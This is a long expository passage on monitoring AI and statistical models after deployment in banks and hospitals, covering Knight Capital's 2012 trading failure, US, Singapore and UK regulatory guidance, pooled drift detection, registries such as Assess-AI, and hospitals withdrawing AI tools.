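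Sharing also has advantages. A vendor that sees a new scam at one bank can protect the other 19 before it reaches them, and it has far more cases to train on than any of its customers. For a small bank, the shared model may well be the safer choice in an ordinary year, even if it makes a rare bad year much worse for everyone.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A fault confined to one firm can still do enormous damage. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, caused a loss of more than $460 million (*Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors*, 2015). The software split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, following fixed rules rather than learning from data. But the failure began with an update, so an adaptive system could fail in the same way.

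The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, investigated and published its findings in an order. The sequence was as follows:

1. The router still contained old code. A feature that stopped it from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled had been in this code, but Knight had moved the feature and never retested the code, as Feldman, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains.
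2. Before 1 August, a technician installed new code but failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody else checked.
3. That morning, customers' orders for a new New York Stock Exchange programme activated the old code on that server. The router could not recognise when the orders had been filled, according to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, so it kept sending more.
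4. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

In 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Averaged over that time, Knight's losses were about $10 million a minute.

At that speed, no weekly accuracy report or committee could have helped. Knight had ignored dozens of error messages before the flood of orders began. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards and failing to review its controls properly. One lesson in WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. A rule that stopped Knight's router once it had traded twice as many shares as customers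 had ordered would have halted it almost immediately, without needing labels or any understanding of the fault.

The fourth step was a rollback, and it failed because customers were already sending orders that the old code could not handle.

### What American guidance now asks of banks

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced the guidance on models that had been in place since 2011. The new guidance, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is usually called SR 26-2, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

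The guidance ties the amount of work to a model's *materiality*, which depends on how much of the bank's business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The table applies the main parts of the guidance to the invented bank's loan model.

| Part | What the guidance describes | What it could mean for the loan model |
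|---|---|---|
| Materiality | Judging the model's importance from its use and the amount of business it affects | High, because it decides most of the bank's lending |
| Validation | Testing the model, generally before first use, and examining its design, assumptions and data | Ask how the training data deal with rejected applicants |
| Outcomes analysis | Comparing the model's outputs with what happened | Compare predicted and actual defaults, at least a year late |
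| Ongoing monitoring | Checking whether changes in customers, products or markets have affected performance | Track the mix of applicants every month |
| Vendor models | Learning how the product works and checking its results, even if the vendor keeps parts of it secret | Ask for the data sources and test results behind each version |

Outcomes analysis alone would have misled the bank with 1,000 applicants, because it would have shown fewer defaults than the model predicted. The validation step is more likely to find the problem because reviewers critically examine how the developers chose their data, but someone has to know enough to ask about the 360 missing people.

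The guidance also suits the pace of fraud better than a strict rule requiring testing first. If the business need is urgent, a bank can use a model before validation is complete, provided it tells users about the limitations and adds controls. For instance, a bank facing a new scam could let an untested version hold suspicious payments for review but not reject them.

### Where the guidance stops

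The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also apply to a smaller bank that has significant exposure to model risk because it uses many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says the guidance generally does not apply to models at smaller banks without that exposure. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) puts this slightly differently, describing the guidance as applicable to all community banks, subject to those limitations.

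The guidance is also not enforceable in itself, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can take actions such as moving money with little human direction. It covers other AI models, including conventional machine learning for fraud and credit. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so a router like Knight's would probably not count as a model, even if a bank owned it.

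In April the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. The FDIC published a request late in the year, but it was about examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

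The OCC partly filled the gap on its own. On 4 November it issued a framework for its examiners that is mainly about generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough for a system that changes through updates or new prompts. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

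### Relief or neglect below $30 billion

The OCC counts any bank with less than $30 billion in assets as a community bank. That category includes both one-branch lenders and institutions with thousands of employees, so the case for relief is much stronger for some banks than for others.

Much formal testing is of little use to a very small bank. A lender that makes 240 loans a year could test annually for a rise in defaults from 4% to 6%, but with the chance of a false alarm kept below 5%, the test would detect the rise only 37% of the time. Paying a consultant to run it every year would be a poor use of money. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate models annually. It also promised not to give a bank negative feedback solely because of how often or how broadly it validated its models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing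 requirements for community banks* (2025).

The opposing argument is that small banks need outside scrutiny because they have little expertise of their own. SR 26-2 describes good practice as "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who understand the model, are independent of those who built it and have enough standing to get it changed. A bank with one analyst is unlikely to have anyone who meets all three conditions. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* reports that regulators have also lost experienced examiners through staff cuts. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged regulators to reverse changes that limit examiners' powers, arguing that these changes leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks.

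Regulators still scrutinize banks' use of AI, however. In June 2026, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that examiners were asking banks how they used AI in lending, how they supervised vendors and whether they could switch systems off. One said that AI came up in every examination (CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). Under the OCC's November framework, examiners should consider a community bank's size, complexity and risk, according to Sheppard's *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks’ Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

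No published comparison shows whether small banks' models have become more or less reliable since the change, which is only months old. The argument for relief seems right for yearly statistical tests at banks with few loans. It is weaker for vendors' models, because a bank that cannot test a model itself has a greater need for evidence that someone else has tested it. The guidance is addressed to banks, so it does not require vendors to provide that evidence.

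Total assets are also a poor measure of model risk. A $2 billion bank that lends nationwide through an automated system could lose more from a bad update than a $40 billion bank whose staff review each large loan. The exception for smaller banks with significant exposure is meant to cover this case, but it works only if the bank or an examiner recognises the exposure.

### Dependence on vendors

A bank may have an AI system without knowing it. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns that a vendor may have added AI in a routine update, so state examiners could ask for software inventories even from a bank that reports using no AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that vendors can also replace a model or introduce agents without changing an existing contract.

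The OCC has acknowledged that community banks have trouble with their core service providers, the companies that run their accounts and other essential systems. In November 2025 it asked for evidence on how these difficulties affect the banks' ability to compete and what it could do to help. Its announcement, *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Announces Additional Actions* (2025), gives no figures for how many banks depend on the same few providers, so we can't tell from it whether the example of 20 banks with one model is realistic.

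In research by Moody's and Risk.net, 52% of commercial banks and 58% of retail banks described their model governance as mature, meaning that they had a central list of models, ranked them by risk and validated them independently. The banks assessed themselves, and Moody's, which published the results in *One inventory, one lifecycle*, sells services in this field. The published summary does not separate small banks from large ones, or models that banks bought from models they built.

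### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's guidelines are broader, covering all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued them on 7 October 2026. They take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

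| | American guidance (SR 26-2) | Singapore's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Mainly banks above $30 billion | All financial institutions |
| Generative and agentic AI | Excluded | Included |
| How the work varies | With the model's materiality and the bank's size and complexity | With the risk from the institution's use of AI |
| Vendors' models | The bank should understand and monitor them | The institution remains accountable, and should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a service whose risks it cannot bring within its limits |
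| In effect | Since April 2026 | From October 2027 |

Singapore relaxes its AI requirements for small firms according to what they use AI for. Basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, are enough if poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm, for instance when staff use AI to proofread emails. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that credit decisions call for much stricter controls. Basing requirements on use fits the risk better than basing them on a firm's assets, because a small lender's bad model does as much harm to each rejected applicant as a large lender's. But a small lender may not have the staff to carry out the stricter controls.

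MAS has tried to reduce that burden. In March 2026 it released a toolkit that 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped write, with a 173-page operational handbook and case studies (The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*). The named contributors are mostly large companies such as DBS and BlackRock, so a small firm would still need someone to work out which parts of the handbook apply to it.

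The United Kingdom's main text, SS1/23, is a statement from the Bank of England's regulatory arm and took effect in 2024. According to Moody's, it extends model oversight to more kinds of decision-support tools and to AI components within other processes. It applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, a criterion that differs from the American threshold but also excludes most small banks. By October 2026 the Bank of England was also pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from AI-related disruption, people familiar with its thinking told Reuters (Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026)).

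A recovery plan is hardest to write for a fraud detector that a small bank rents. If the bank switches the detector off, fraudsters may notice within hours. If it blocks every doubtful payment, customers cannot pay their bills. The bank could fall back on a few fixed rules, such as a low limit on payments to new recipients, and have staff review exceptions by telephone. At 200,000 payments a month, a rule that stopped 1% of them would create 2,000 calls, or about 170 hours of work at five minutes each.

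## Doing the work with less, or not deploying

A hospital that cannot spare 300 hours a year for audits, or a bank that cannot spare 170 hours for telephone calls, can reduce the work in five ways. Each eases some, but not all, of the shortages of money, skilled staff, labelled cases and access to the vendor's model.

| Response | Eases a shortage of | Leaves a shortage of | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
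| Ranking systems by risk | Money, staff | Labelled cases, access | A system ranked as low-risk does serious damage |
| Simpler or locked models with an expiry date | Staff, and access if the formula is public | Labelled cases | The wards change the day after a check |
| Monitoring by the vendor | Staff, access | Labelled cases, unless hospitals send outcomes back | The hospital's own template causes the fault |
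| Monitoring shared among organisations | Money, staff, labelled cases for common faults | Labelled cases for local faults, access | One member gets worse while the average holds |
| Withdrawal to a fallback | All four, for the system withdrawn | Money and staff for the fallback | The fallback is worse than the faulty system |

### Checking the riskiest systems first

*AI Monitoring* reports what a group of health care organisations learned when the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) brought them together. It recommends sorting AI tools into tiers, so that a model that influences the treatment of very ill patients gets more frequent checks than one that schedules appointments.

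Auditing ten models in ten settings every quarter, at the repeat rate of 75 hours per audit, takes 3,000 hours a year. If the hospital instead audits two of them twice a year and three once a year, and spends an hour a month on each of the other five, the total falls to 585 hours.

An hour a month is realistic for routine checks once the tools exist. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes a dashboard at the Mayo Clinic for a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The team built it in six months. Four people take month-long turns checking it every Monday and Thursday. Each check takes 5 to 10 minutes if nothing is wrong, which adds up to 9 to 17 hours a year.

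The dashboard tracks the model's 126 inputs, its scores, missing values and the number of daily predictions. It once showed troponin tests gradually declining. The team found that doctors were still ordering the tests, but the laboratory had adopted a new code that the model did not recognise. Ward staff get a colour-coded message. Yellow means they should use the scores with caution, for example because the scores are a day old, and red means they should not use the tool.

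Mayo published the dashboard's code, so another hospital could build on it. But the routine hours don't include building the dashboard or investigating faults, and Mayo had a data science team to do both. The dashboard also uses no outcome labels, so it can miss concept drift.

Ranking depends on knowing what each system can do. The note-writing software at UW Health drafts documents, so many hospitals would put it in a low tier, yet the accuracy of its diagnosis codes fell by more than half. The invented hospital's version 2 began reading free text after an update, which should have moved it up a tier, so a hospital has to rank a system again after every material update. American bank guidance uses a $30 billion threshold to rank by the size of the organisation, which is an even cruder method.

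IHI suggests that a clinician, a data scientist and someone from IT share responsibility for each model. It also concedes that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. At a minimum, it calls for a fixed schedule, named measures and thresholds that trigger a formal review. The measures need to be chosen carefully, because one model for predicting heart failure readmissions passed the usual AUROC threshold even though most of the patients it flagged were not readmitted.

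### Models that expire

An *expiry date* takes a locked model out of use on a fixed day unless somebody has shown that it still works. Without one, a model usually runs until somebody shows that it has failed.

A hospital could set the expiry period by dividing the drop in AUROC it will tolerate by the fastest rate of decline it considers likely. In Münster, the AUROC of the model for one antibiotic and *Klebsiella* fell by 0.25 over 18 months. If that decline was steady, a hospital that tolerates a drop of 0.05 should let the model expire after less than four months. For the *Staphylococcus* model, whose AUROC fell by 0.10, the period would be nine months.

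Sudden changes are harder to plan for. A fault that starts at a random point in a 12-month period continues for six months on average before the model expires. The hospital can shorten this time by ending the period early after certain events, such as the introduction of a new laboratory machine, treatment or software version.

The harder problem is that, on the expiry date, a hospital may have too few cases to show that a good model still works. A hospital with 30 deteriorating patients a year might require evidence that sensitivity is above 80%, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model that is exactly at 80%. The model would then have to catch at least 28 of the 30. A model whose true sensitivity is 90% would do this only 41% of the time, so the hospital would switch off a good model more often than not. It could instead accept the vendor's results from many hospitals, together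 with its own check of the inputs and a review of the patients the model missed. The hospital can get this evidence, although it is a weaker guide to how the model performs on its own patients.

Simpler models are easier to keep safe after deployment. If a score uses five vital signs and a published formula, the hospital does not need a laboratory feed, a rented language model or the vendor's permission to recalibrate it. But the score may catch fewer patients than a complex model would, and it can still go out of date.

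### Should vendors have to monitor?

A vendor with 300 customers can run one check for all of them and can inspect the model. In their Stanford policy brief, Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring vendors of healthcare AI to set up monitoring after deployment. They point out that nearly all methods for estimating a model's confidence need its training data or internal parts, which hospitals cannot see in most commercial products. Their own ensemble monitor needs neither, but it requires labelled scans and computing power.

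The main objection is that the vendor sees a patient's score, such as 0.20, but learns whether the patient deteriorated only if the hospital reports the outcome. It also cannot see faults caused by local arrangements, such as UW Health's shortened template. And a vendor that monitors its own product has a commercial reason to choose lenient thresholds. A duty to monitor would therefore need to require the vendor to give each hospital its own results, with the thresholds stated in advance.

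In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, an American policy organisation, Coleman and Pencina (2025) argue for a much narrower approach. They would add AI-specific surveillance only where a device's output is unpredictable, meaning that the same input may give different outputs, and a failure could do meaningful harm. Other devices would rely on the safety reporting that hospitals already do.

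For devices that adapt to new data, Coleman and Pencina propose *periodic revalidation*, which reruns the manufacturer's original tests at lengthening intervals. For devices whose output varies by design, such as language models, they propose collecting errors and other results from live use. Hospitals with the same device would share summary figures through a registry.

They have good reasons to limit the work. The FDA lacks the staff to watch every device and has limited power to order surveillance after release. Every additional duty also raises the price of AI, which widens the gap between rich and poor hospitals. They expect manufacturers to take part voluntarily, because finding faults early reduces their legal liability. That is plausible, but Owens and colleagues suggest that institutions can escape liability by not knowing about harm, which would be a reason not to look for faults.

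Coleman and Pencina's definition of unpredictability leaves out much of the danger. The Veterans Health Administration's locked model would always return the same score for the same patient data, so rerunning its original tests would not reveal that its false alarms had increased. Coleman and Pencina partly allow for this problem by counting training data that do not represent a hospital's patients as grounds for surveillance, and by proposing that hospitals be able to add their own data to the tests. But somebody first has to notice that the patients or their treatment have changed.

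Potential harm is a better basis than unpredictability for deciding which systems to monitor. The Stanford proposal deals better with locked models, while the Paragon proposal is more realistic about cost. Requiring monitoring only for products that could cause serious harm, whether locked or not, would keep most of both advantages. Hospitals would still have to look for local faults.

### Twenty-three hospitals and one average

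Testing for a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% requires 3,450 scored patients. One hospital that scores 1,500 patients a year would take 2.3 years to reach that number, while 23 such hospitals pooling their results would take about five weeks. If a bad update has damaged the model at every hospital, the pooled test will probably detect it.

A local fault almost disappears in the same average. If sensitivity drops to 80% at one hospital and stays at 90% at the other 22, the pooled figure is

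(22 × 90% + 80%) / 23 = 89.6%.

The group would need data from about 30,000 deteriorating patients to detect a fall of 0.4 points, which would take 43 years to collect. The affected hospital would find the fault much sooner on its own.

The remedy is to compare each hospital against the pooled data. A hospital working alone has to estimate its old sensitivity from its own few cases, whereas the group already has a precise figure. The table shows how long each test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting the fault, with 30 deteriorating patients a year at each hospital.

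| Test | Deteriorating patients needed after the change | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 hospitals together, fault at every hospital | 69 | 5 weeks |
| All 23 together, fault at one hospital | About 30,000 | 43 years |
| One hospital against its own past | 157 | 5.2 years |
| One hospital against the group's standard | 69 | 2.3 years |
| One hospital against the standard, with stricter limits on false alarms | 142 | 4.7 years |
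| Six hospitals with the same new laboratory machine, against the standard | 69 | 4 to 5 months |

The stricter limits cut the chance of at least one false alarm among the 23 hospitals from 69% to 5%. They also double the number of cases each hospital needs and use up most of the time it gained from the shared standard.

Comparing each hospital with the group also assumes that the model worked equally well everywhere to begin with. If a hospital treats unusually complicated patients and the model's normal sensitivity there is 85%, the comparison will eventually indicate a fault even though nothing has changed.

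Grouping hospitals by a suspected cause works better, as with the six that use the same machine, but someone has to suspect the machine first, and input checks can help with that. If lactate readings jump at one hospital and stay level at 22 others, the group can see the difference within weeks without any labels. Pooling helps little when a fault at one small hospital leaves the inputs unchanged.

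### Registries, certificates and laboratories

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, a shared registry for imaging AI introduced in late 2024. Each site submits the software's results, details of the scans and the text of radiologists' reports. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the site then receives the rate at which the software agrees with the reports, along with the rates nationally and at similar facilities. At launch, ACR said it would compare sites using identical or similar products.

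The fee is $1,500 for an organisation with up to five radiologists and five imaging locations, rising to $12,500 for one with more than 55 of each. Organisations new to ACR's registries also pay a one-time fee of $500. The fee schedule does not specify whether the main fee is annual. At $50 an hour, $1,500 would pay for 30 hours of staff time, or 40% of a 75-hour repeat audit. The site's own staff still have to connect the systems, remove patients' details and investigate any problem.

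ACR keeps labelling costs low by having a language model extract the finding from each radiologist's report, such as whether the radiologist saw a bleed, so radiologists don't have to annotate the scans again. But the labels are not independent of the software if the radiologist saw its result before writing the report. If the software misses a bleed and the radiologist relies on it, the report matches the software's result and the registry records a success.

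According to ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide*, the national dashboard combines data from all sites and vendors, so its averages could not reveal a fault at one site. ACR has partly addressed this problem by also giving each facility its own reports. In Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms*, Wald warned that a model may not work well in a hospital whose patients differ from those it learned from. He also said of the registry that sharing spares each practice from inventing its own monitoring.

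Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that only four health systems were fully live in the registry at first, with dozens more signing contracts or connecting. The registry could grow quickly because, according to AHRA's *ARCH-AI Assess-AI Helping Hospital Administrators Advance Responsible AI in Medical Imaging*, thousands of imaging facilities already send data to other ACR registries. In 2026, ACR approved a practice standard for imaging AI and published the registry's technical design.

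ACR also has a recognition scheme, ARCH-AI, whose criteria include keeping a list of algorithms, monitoring their performance and contributing to the Assess-AI registry (Imaging Technology News, 2024). When Radiology Business counted 22 health systems with 965 facilities in the scheme, only four systems were fully live in Assess-AI. Membership therefore did not guarantee that a hospital was already sending data to the registry.

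The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, offers a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI. It covers monitoring and four other areas but does not validate individual products (Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Small rural hospitals with critical access status can also apply (Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The first health system to earn the certificate was a large one (Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH becomes first health system to earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). A certificate like this can push a hospital to appoint someone to do the monitoring, but it doesn't supply that person or the labels they need.

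The Coalition for Health AI has proposed outside laboratories that would test products on data from several health systems and publish the results. Coleman and Pencina doubt that hospitals could pay for them, and they cite concerns that large, wealthy hospitals would supply most of the data. They also discuss having an accredited unit in every hospital to test AI locally, but most hospitals could not staff one, and hundreds of units would repeat the same work. Outside laboratories would be more useful to a small hospital if they broke down results by type of hospital, because it could then check how a product performed at hospitals like itself.

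NHS England put £21 million into AI for chest X-rays and CT scans, or about £320,000 for each of 66 hospital trusts. Nuffield Trust's *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* explains that 12 regional imaging networks took part. Individual trusts still had to agree to contracts, which caused delays. *Early NHS rollout of chest AI reveals complex, slow progress* reports that 24 trusts were using the tools clinically by November 2024, almost a year after the target date, and 43 were by June 2025.

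The English programme provides more evidence about joint purchasing than joint monitoring. Wang and Wang suggest that regional platforms could also host and monitor AI for hospitals with few resources. They warn that this may just move the work to a regional team whose capacity nobody has measured, so the hospitals have to agree in advance who pays and who responds to an alarm.

### Two systems that hospitals switched off

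A 2,000-bed government hospital in Southeast Asia shut down a chatbot after less than 15 months. Yeow, Cleland and colleagues (2026) followed it through interviews and meeting minutes in *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*. Staff could ask it who was on duty, what a guideline recommended or which drugs the pharmacy stocked. In an emergency department trial, it cut the time to look up a roster from two or three minutes to less than ten seconds.

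The hospital launched the chatbot for wider use on 11 December 2023, with 1,000 licences for 6,000 staff. Many went to senior doctors, who could already find the information on their office computers. When the project team gave licences to junior doctors and nurses instead, activations and queries rose fourfold.

Then the agency that ran the hospital's IT began vetting every upload, so the chatbot's information went out of date. In about July 2024 the hospital moved its rosters to a new app that could not connect to the chatbot, so the chatbot lost the content people used most. Some departments also switched to a new shared folder system. When the hospital had to decide whether to buy 2,000 licences, the project team compared the low use with the costs of licences, secure hosting and support staff, and recommended closure. The chatbot shut down on 28 February 2025.

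A check of the chatbot's language processing would not have predicted this, because the main problem was its data supply. The exit was relatively easy because the replacements were already in use. Even so, the hospital and the company kept meeting after the closure to review the project and discuss the exit. Wang and Wang found no other direct evidence on permanently shutting down an AI system in use at a hospital, and nobody has published what this exit cost.

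Outside operational AI, a multi-site NHS trust withdrew a tool that sorted chest X-rays by urgency. *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology* (Packer, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent to 187 staff two months later, which received 40 replies. Seventy per cent of respondents thought the AI had benefited patients, about the same share as when it was in use. Some were relieved that the extra work had ended, and others missed the tool. One person who reported on scans had come to rely on it.

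After the tool was withdrawn, 35% of respondents reported a logistical burden, compared with 26% late in its use. With so few replies, the difference could easily be due to chance. Only five replies came from staff who report on scans, the people most likely to notice a clinical loss.

It is unclear what patients lose when a hospital withdraws such a tool. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, NHS staff called the usual process for reporting chest X-rays overwhelming and unsustainable, and thought AI had largely succeeded in getting urgent patients to a CT scan sooner. But Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* describes an NHS trial in which prioritising X-rays with AI did not make diagnosis faster. The researchers concluded that hospitals also had to speed up the steps that follow. The trial is better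 evidence about speed than staff impressions, though it may not have tested the same tool that the staff were describing.

### What to settle before buying

A hospital has the most influence over the terms of an exit before it signs the contract. Wang and Wang, Packer and colleagues, and *Achieving health equity through conversational AI* all recommend planning for withdrawal. Between them, and with the invented hospital in mind, a buyer should have:

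- a stated format for exporting its data, and a date by which the vendor deletes its copy;
- a right to end the contract, a notice period on both sides, and a promise of the vendor's help during the exit;
- removal instructions and a list of the other systems that would stop working;
- a fallback that staff have practised, with enough hours to run it;
- money for a transition period;
- a named person who can stop the system, and conditions that trigger a review;
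- a plan for telling staff and, where it affects them, patients.

Wang and Wang suggest reviewing a system if few people use it, another system does the same job, a risk remains unresolved, the vendor ends support, or the recurring work outweighs the benefit. Nobody has tested these proposals.

The fallback can be the largest cost. If all 300 beds in the invented hospital are full and a nurse spends one minute every four hours adding up each patient's warning signs, the fallback paper chart takes 30 hours of nursing time a day. A hospital that has not budgeted for those hours will be tempted to keep using a model it no longer trusts.

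### Whether to deploy without monitoring

In Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021), *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy*, monitoring after release is one of four stages in a sufficient evaluation of AI for health care. On that view, a hospital that cannot monitor a system is using something that nobody has finished evaluating. The argument against deploying it runs as follows:

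1. A system that is safe at installation can become unsafe later.
2. If the organisation does not monitor the system, nobody will discover this before serious harm occurs.
3. An organisation should not expose people to a risk of serious harm that nobody would discover in time.
4. This organisation cannot monitor the system.
5. It should therefore not deploy it.

Ample evidence shows that safe systems can become unsafe. Whether anyone would discover the problem depends on the failure. A vendor or registry might find a fault common to many sites, and nurses would notice if scores stopped arriving, but a local decline of ten points could go undetected for years. The weakest step in the argument for not deploying is the rule against exposing people to an undiscovered risk, because it covers the harm from using the system but not the harm from going without it.

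Suppose a rural clinic with no specialist within realistic reach sees 1,000 people with diabetes a year, 50 of whom have eye disease that threatens their sight. Without screening, five of the 50 notice symptoms and get to a distant hospital in time. Screening software as good as the system in the Thai trial, which caught 91% of such cases, would find about 45. If the software then got worse without anybody noticing, and everyone it missed felt reassured and stayed at home, the clinic's patients would still be better off with it as long as it found more than five of the 50, or 10%.

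In a town where specialists already grade every photograph and catch 85% of cases, the share of cases the same software catches can fall by only six percentage points before patients would be better off without it. Detecting that drop takes about 165 people with the disease, and at 50 a year the town would need more than three years to see that many. The town should not replace its specialists with software it cannot monitor, but the rural clinic has a strong case for using it.

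False alarms weaken the rural clinic's case. If the software wrongly flags 5% of healthy eyes, about 48 people a year make a long journey for nothing. If that share rose to 50%, about 475 people would, and the longer queue at the hospital could delay treatment for those who need it. The clinic can detect such a rise by counting referrals, which doesn't require labels.

Patients may still be able to get care without the software. The same money might pay for a specialist to grade the photographs remotely, or for transport to the hospital. Even if deploying the software is justified, the vendor is still responsible for monitoring it. Otherwise, the places with the least care would permanently get the least-tested software.

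Five kinds of evidence would help to decide in a given setting.

| Evidence | Supports deploying | Supports waiting |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to patients without the system | Most get no diagnosis | Specialists find most cases |
| The worst decline at similar sites | Still much better than the alternative | Worse than the alternative |
| Whether staff would notice a failure | It shows up in referrals or other simple counts | It looks like normal use |
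| Harm from a wrong result | An unnecessary journey | Dangerous treatment, or a patient who stops seeking help |
| What else the money could buy | Little | Remote specialists or transport |

The rural clinic can also do a little monitoring. Each year, a remote specialist could recheck 100 photographs chosen at random from those the software cleared, which would take about eight hours at five minutes each. If the software's detection rate had fallen to 10%, nearly 5% of the people it cleared would have the disease. The specialist would then have an 86% chance of finding at least three cases in the sample, compared with less than 2% if the software were still working properly. The same check would barely help the town, because a fall in the detection rate from 91% to 85% would raise the expected number of missed cases in the sample only from 0.5 to 0.8.
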